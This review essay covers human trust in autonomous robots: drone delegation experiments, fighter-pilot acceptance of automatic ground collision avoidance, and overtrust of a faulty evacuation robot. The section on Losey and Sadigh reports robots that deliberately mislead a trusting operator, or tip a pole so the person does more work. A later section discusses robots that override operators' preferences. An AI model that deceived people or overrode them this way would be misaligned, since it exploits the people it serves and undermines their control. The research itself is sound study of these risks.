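Participants decided whether to let a drone choose between two places to search. One place often offered more targets but had worse weather, so the drone was more likely to fail there. Participants could take control themselves, but lost 3 points if they did. The drone was either highly capable or not, and either sought or avoided risks, which made four types. Participants saw the results of five searches, then made six more decisions about mapping and firefighting without learning the results.

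The researchers told half of the participants that they were working with a robot. After all three tasks, between 53% and 70% of this group correctly identified their drone's type, depending on the type. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. People can therefore learn something about a robot's aims just by watching what it does, although many still got them wrong.

Reported trust alone was a relatively poor predictor of whether people delegated. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. A model with only trust scored 82 points worse than one that also included the drone's perceived capability, its perceived willingness to take risks, and the participant's own preference. A difference of more than 10 is usually strong evidence for the better model.

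The match between the drone's aims and the participant's preferences explains much of this. Participants rated the risk-seeking drones about 0.24 higher for risk-taking on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the model, a difference of that size lowers the odds of delegating by about 35% for people who prefer the safer option and raises them by about 70% for people who prefer the riskier one. Yet on average, people who saw the drone as more willing to take risks reported slightly more trust in it. A cautious operator might therefore report trusting a risk-seeking robot but still take control from it.

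Participants also applied what they had learned to new tasks. Their ratings of the drone's capability changed less between searching and mapping, which both required photographs, than between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its attitude to risk changed less between searching and firefighting, which both involved risky choices, than between searching and mapping. So when a robot picks a new goal, such as fighting a fire, an operator who has never seen it do that may already have an opinion about how much risk it will take.

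The other half of the participants believed another person was making the drone's decisions, although the same software made them. They reported more trust than the robot group but did not delegate significantly more often. All participants risked only points and a chance of a $10 bonus, so people with more to lose might weigh capability and aims differently.

A robot can also seem to share people's values without affecting their decisions. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, asked 17 people to choose words for pictures alongside two talking robot heads. One head described pictures in terms of human experience, such as having someone to care for you, while the other mentioned only visual details such as colours. Participants thought the first robot was more loyal and looked at it more, but their choices showed no clear preference for its opinions.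 The robots otherwise behaved the same way, so the first seemed more loyal only because of how it talked.

### When the operator doesn't know the robot's objective

The robots in these experiments were not designed to hide their aims. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied what happens when a robot knows both its own objective and the operator's, but the operator knows only their own. They define trust as the operator's assumption that the robot acts only to pursue its objective, and not to influence what the operator believes.

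In their example, a person and a robot carry plates to a table over two rounds. Each gains a point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it. Only one of them can carry plates in a given round, up to a limit of two. The carrier loses points equal to the square of the number of plates carried that round, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot or 0.25 for the person.

| | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
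|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's objective | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot misleads a trusting person | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot misleads the person by bringing only one plate in the first round. Carrying a second would raise its penalty from 0.2 to 0.8, which is worthwhile for an extra point. But the trusting person assumes a robot would leave the second plate only if the penalty for carrying it were too high, so the person brings two plates in the next round. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

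The robot deceived the person because it had a different objective and an accurate model of how the person learns, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. A robot can therefore use its knowledge of an operator to serve or exploit them, depending on whose objective it pursues. In a second simulation, where a person and a robot pushed a table together, misleading the person improved the outcome for both, so deception doesn't always hurt the operator.

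Ten volunteers worked with a simulated robot to keep a pole balanced on a cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other version's objective also rewarded human effort, so it tipped the pole at the start of each trial to get the person to take over. People did more of the work with the second version (p < 0.001), but the pole spent less time upright (p < 0.05).

They also misunderstood its aims. Both versions of the robot aimed to keep the pole upright, but agreement that the robot had this aim was 5.6 on a 7-point scale for the helpful version and 3.5 for the other. Yet people felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.5 and 5.1, p = 0.38). An operator's confidence that they know a robot's aims is therefore weak evidence that they do.

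Losey and Sadigh suggest that this approach could help in rehabilitation, where a robot that does too much can stop a patient from exercising. A therapist could get the same effort from the patient by openly explaining that the robot will do less so the patient has to do more. The experiment didn't include a robot that gave this explanation.

### Should a robot copy the operator's trade-off?

A robot that adopts the operator's weights can also adopt the operator's mistakes. Stanford AI Lab's *modeling risky humans*, which summarizes *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), explains that people often choose a safer option under uncertainty even when its expected outcome is worse. The robot can easily mistake such a choice for a preference.

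Suppose an operator gives health a weight of 0.7, and an injury and a delay again deduct 10 points each. They should send the armoured vehicle only if the chance of a threat is above 43%, but they read a 20% chance as 50% and send it. A robot that assumes they understood the figure will infer a health weight above 0.83 and start recommending the vehicle at every 20% site. Following each of these recommendations loses an average of 1.6 points by the operator's real weights. The operator will probably trust the robot more because it agrees with them.

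Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an operator's personal values may not be the best ones for the team's task. They suggest that a robot might do better with weights somewhere between its own and those of an extremely cautious operator. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a study of teams in which the robot could override people's preferences. Performance was better when the robot adapted to how cooperative each person was than when it always obeyed.

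The best reply is that the operator is entitled to decide how much risk to accept. No sensor can determine how much time is worth losing to avoid an injury, and the soldier who faces the danger has a better claim to decide that than the robot's designer. If the robot replaces the operator's weighting of time and injury with its own, it may score well on a measure that the operator never agreed to.

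This reply covers the operator's weights but not their factual beliefs. A robot could use the operator's weight of 0.7 and still point out that a 20% chance of a threat doesn't justify the delay. To do this, it would have to distinguish an unusual preference from a misunderstanding, and choices alone are often not enough because both can lead to the same action. The robot could ask the operator how likely a threat would have to be before they sent the vehicle. An answer of 20% would suggest a real preference for safety, while 43% would suggest that they had misread the risk.

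A robot can model an operator's biases without copying them. For example, it can expect an operator to choose too cautiously, and plan around that, without becoming too cautious itself. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* reports that a model of how people handle risk predicted their actions more accurately and improved the team's performance. In simulations, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* found that an agent coordinated better when it adapted to its partner's unknown attitude to risk than when it assumed the partner was rational.

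The operator has less claim to set the weights when other people bear the consequences. A soldier who accepts more danger to save time may put a teammate at risk, and one who insists on using the vehicle at every site may delay help for someone else. Bhat and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance of pain against long-term health. The patient might want to stop today but also want to walk again next year, so even a robot that serves only the patient has to decide which preference to follow.

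## Field trials, operator surveys and training practice

Participants in Bhat and colleagues' experiments risked only simulated injuries, but a pilot who relies on an unreliable machine can die. People with that much at stake may judge a machine more carefully than students do, or they may have less time to judge it. Researchers have less control when they study these people in the field, because they can't make an aircraft's software fail in flight to see which pilots notice.

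### Fighter pilots and automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a US Air Force F-16 when it is about to hit the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright.

*Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides cleared for public release, reports that pilots initially showed "fierce resistance" to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, despite the lives it could save. One likely worry was that it would take the controls when nothing was wrong. The designers ranked preventing such unneeded interventions above recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*.

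An invented example shows why that order can make sense for a safety system. Suppose one design prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but its needless manoeuvres lead 30% of pilots to switch it off. It would prevent about 69% of crashes overall. A second design that prevents only 90% of crashes when it is on, but that 98% of pilots leave on, would prevent about 88%.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year. Pilots generally accepted the system, and the researchers judged their trust in it appropriate. That trust developed with the system's record, including the lives it had saved, but the pilots kept a healthy scepticism. They also tended to blame faults on hardware. If the pilots were right about the cause, their trust was specific in Lee and See's sense, because a broken sensor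 in one aircraft is no reason to doubt the software in the rest. Otherwise, they were ignoring evidence of a problem. Guo and colleagues' model of trust can't represent either case, because it doesn't account for the cause of a failure.

*Distrust of Automation* reports only four confirmed saves. Saves are persuasive because the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground, but they don't give a success rate on their own. Even if the system had never failed to prevent a crash, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. Pilots also need to know how the system performed in flight tests and when it failed.

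According to the slides, trust grew partly because of transparency, but also because of interviews and surveys of pilots, visibility and repeated redesign. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) point to the close fit between the engineers' and test pilots' cultures. With so many influences at once, nobody can tell how much transparency contributed.

Transparency may also have had a side effect. Ho and colleagues found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate the system's action could change how they fly on operations. For example, a pilot who can see how close the system is to taking over might fly nearer to the ground than before, which would make the flight more dangerous.

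*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong link between how useful they thought the system was and their use of it. The link doesn't show which came first, since pilots who use a system may come to see its value.

Auto-GCAS overrides its operator, much as the rebel agents would. But it does so to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which the pilot also wants, so pilots' acceptance of it is weak evidence of how they would respond to an aircraft that abandoned its mission for a different one.

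### Trust in more autonomous aircraft

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed data from over 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023. They argue that lists of factors, like those in the meta-analyses, give a static picture of trust. Their case study instead follows how changes in those factors affect trust, trust thresholds and behaviour. Test crews look for faults as part of their job, so their trust may develop differently from that of ordinary crews.

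Experienced pilots may also be better than students at distrusting only the unreliable machine. People sometimes lose trust in a whole system because one part of it is unreliable, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports research by the US Air Force and two contractors in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Studies of students may therefore overstate how much one unreliable drone reduces an expert's trust in the others.

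### Capture the flag with robot boats

In Project Aquaticus, people in motorised kayaks play capture the flag with autonomous boats. The project began on the Charles River at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015 and moved to the US Military Academy at West Point in 2019. Each team in the early experiments had two people and two robots (*Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, 2024). The players gave their boats voice commands (Novitzky, Fitzgerald and colleagues, *Integrating a Multi-Modal Interface in an On-Water Human-Robot Teaming Testbed*, 2020). A player can tell a boat to attack or defend, for instance, and it continues until it gets a new order.

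*Exploring Human-Robot Trust During Teaming in a Real-World Testbed* (Robinette, Novitzky and colleagues, 2019) reports seven competitions of a smaller game, with one person playing against one robot on half the court. Participants indicated more trust in robots that behaved more aggressively.

This result is surprising if you expect people to trust a cautious robot more. It suggests that operators might welcome a robot that pursues the team's goal forcefully, and that a robot with a trust motivator might learn to attack more often. But the robot was still playing the game aggressively rather than replacing it with a goal of its own, so the result bears more on the robot's weights than on its choice of goals.

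The competitions also can't show that aggression caused the trust. An aggressive boat may win more often, and its intentions may be easier to read because it heads straight for the flag. If players based their trust only on results, they would trust a boat that won 7 games in 10 more than one that won 4 in 10. To isolate the effect of aggression, researchers would have to compare aggressive and cautious boats with equal records and equally clear intentions.

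It is also unclear what trust in an opponent means, since the opponent is trying to stop the player from winning. The players may have been judging the robot's ability, or imagining it on their own side. Aggression also carries little risk in a game where a failed attack loses a virtual flag. If a reckless robot could sink their boats, cautious kayakers might be reluctant to hand it control, like the cautious people in Xie and colleagues' drone experiment.

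### Following a faulty robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports more worrying results from a staged fire in a real building. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. According to GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the researchers' own institute, the robot sometimes went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one.

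The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. From those 13, we can estimate that at least 75% of people who had seen the robot perform badly would probably still follow it.

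The researchers also tried more serious failures with another 16 people. An experimenter told some of them that the robot was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it must all have been among the 16.

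These results contrast with those from a virtual version of the task. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of a maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and trust was strongly correlated with the decision to use the robot (0.745).

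One explanation is that danger makes people defer to the robot. GTRI's researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, and *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility to it. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. In the maze, people had to decide about the robot in advance, while the people in the building opened a door and found the robot already pointing.

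Participants also had some reason to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered by, so a different exit could have been safer. Even the robot that went in circles had eventually reached the conference room, which suggested that it could find its way around the building, though slowly. The dark room is a better test of excessive trust, but few people faced it. Wagner also reports, in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that few participants noticed the exit sign and that participants rated the emergency low on realism. Some may have followed because they saw no alternative or suspected that the fire was fake.

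*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes a later study in which researchers set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people. It reports that 95.28% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people, so it probably excludes a few participants. The result confirms that people readily follow evacuation robots, but following a robot is not misuse when the robot is right.

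However, people don't always follow a robot in an evacuation. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another group's simulated evacuation in which a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. In one of his group's virtual experiments, significantly more people followed a robot that led them all the way than followed a series of robots that each pointed to the next.

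Evacuees also differ from operators in that they can't stop or correct the robot, as Robinette, Howard and Wagner point out. They can only follow it or ignore it. An operator with time to check the robot's route might do better, but people first have to recognise that the robot has failed. In pilot runs of the maze, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

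Wagner warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in real emergencies. He notes that a robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. Robinette wants robots to warn people when not to trust them. Webb and Hunt's framework for keeping trust sufficient includes similar timely warnings. In Wagner's example, the robot could give such a warning only if it could detect that its map was wrong.

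### Training operators as handlers

The evacuees had to rely on a robot they had met only minutes earlier. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who operate autonomous systems in war should know them as well as a handler knows a military dog. His argument concerns opaque systems, whose workings are too complex for people to follow.

Wood uses the researchers Malle and Ullman's four grounds for trust, which are whether something is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Passing many tests can show that an opaque system is reliable and capable. If it holds back whenever civilians might be hurt, people could reasonably call it ethical as well. People also trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, so Wood concludes that trust doesn't require transparency.

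He thinks trust depends more on familiarity than on explanations. A dog handler can't explain how the animal's brain works but can sense when it is likely to misbehave, and pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their vehicles. This matters in combat, where there may be no time to read an explanation. Explanations also help only if the operator trusts them, and a system that gives wrong ones may lose more trust than one that gives none.

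Handlers would start working with the system while it was still in training. They would learn what data it trained on, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it was safe and lawful to use, and would be accountable for what it did. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

Trying to break the system is probably the most valuable part of this plan, because ordinary practice reveals few rare faults. If a system fails once in 500 missions, a handler who has watched 100 missions has an 82% chance of having seen no failures. Without a deliberate search for the system's limits, familiarity could make that handler overconfident.

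Wood's own example of pets shows the same risk. He observes that owners often trust an animal more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist understands its behavior better. This is evidence that familiarity raises trust, but not that it makes trust accurate. Wood concedes that familiarity may not directly improve predictions, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

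He admits several other ways in which machines differ from dogs:

- A fault can spread through a network to many machines at once, while a dog's mistake usually stays with one dog.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy. Machines make them because of programming errors, bad or poisoned training data, or enemy jamming, so handlers have to watch for different signs.
- Armies want to be able to sacrifice machines. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.
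- A dog can show sincere loyalty, but it is unclear whether a machine could be sincere at all.

Wood suggests limiting attachment by pairing a handler with a program that can move between vehicles, so that losing a vehicle doesn't mean losing the teammate. This might make soldiers less likely to risk their lives for a damaged robot, but it doesn't address faults that spread. If 20 handlers have trained with copies of the same program, they may all have the same blind spot, and a situation none of them has seen could make every copy fail at once. It would also seem unfair to blame a handler for poisoned data that no amount of practice would have exposed.

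The case for transparency is strongest in situations that a handler's past experience doesn't cover. Handlers learn from experience how a system usually behaves, but a display can show them what it is responding to now. In the first RoboLeader experiment, a short reason helped participants reject wrong suggestions without slowing them down. This weakens the objection that explanations take too long, at least for short explanations, though the participants were not in combat.

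Wood agrees that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, and that a system whose processes people can inspect could be safer to use. But he warns that explanations might also create false confidence and dull a handler's instincts. He calls his proposal a sketch and says that only thorough research on real teams can settle how explanations affect them. Such research would have to compare handlers with equally experienced operators who had not helped train the system, test both groups with and without explanations, and include situations that were new to everyone.

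A robot that chooses its own goals would be especially hard to manage by intuition. Unlike a dog handler, who can see the dog leave its patrol to chase something, the operator of an underwater vehicle that is out of contact can't see it abandon a survey. The operator would need a record like the Goal Lifecycle's to decide whether to send the vehicle out again.
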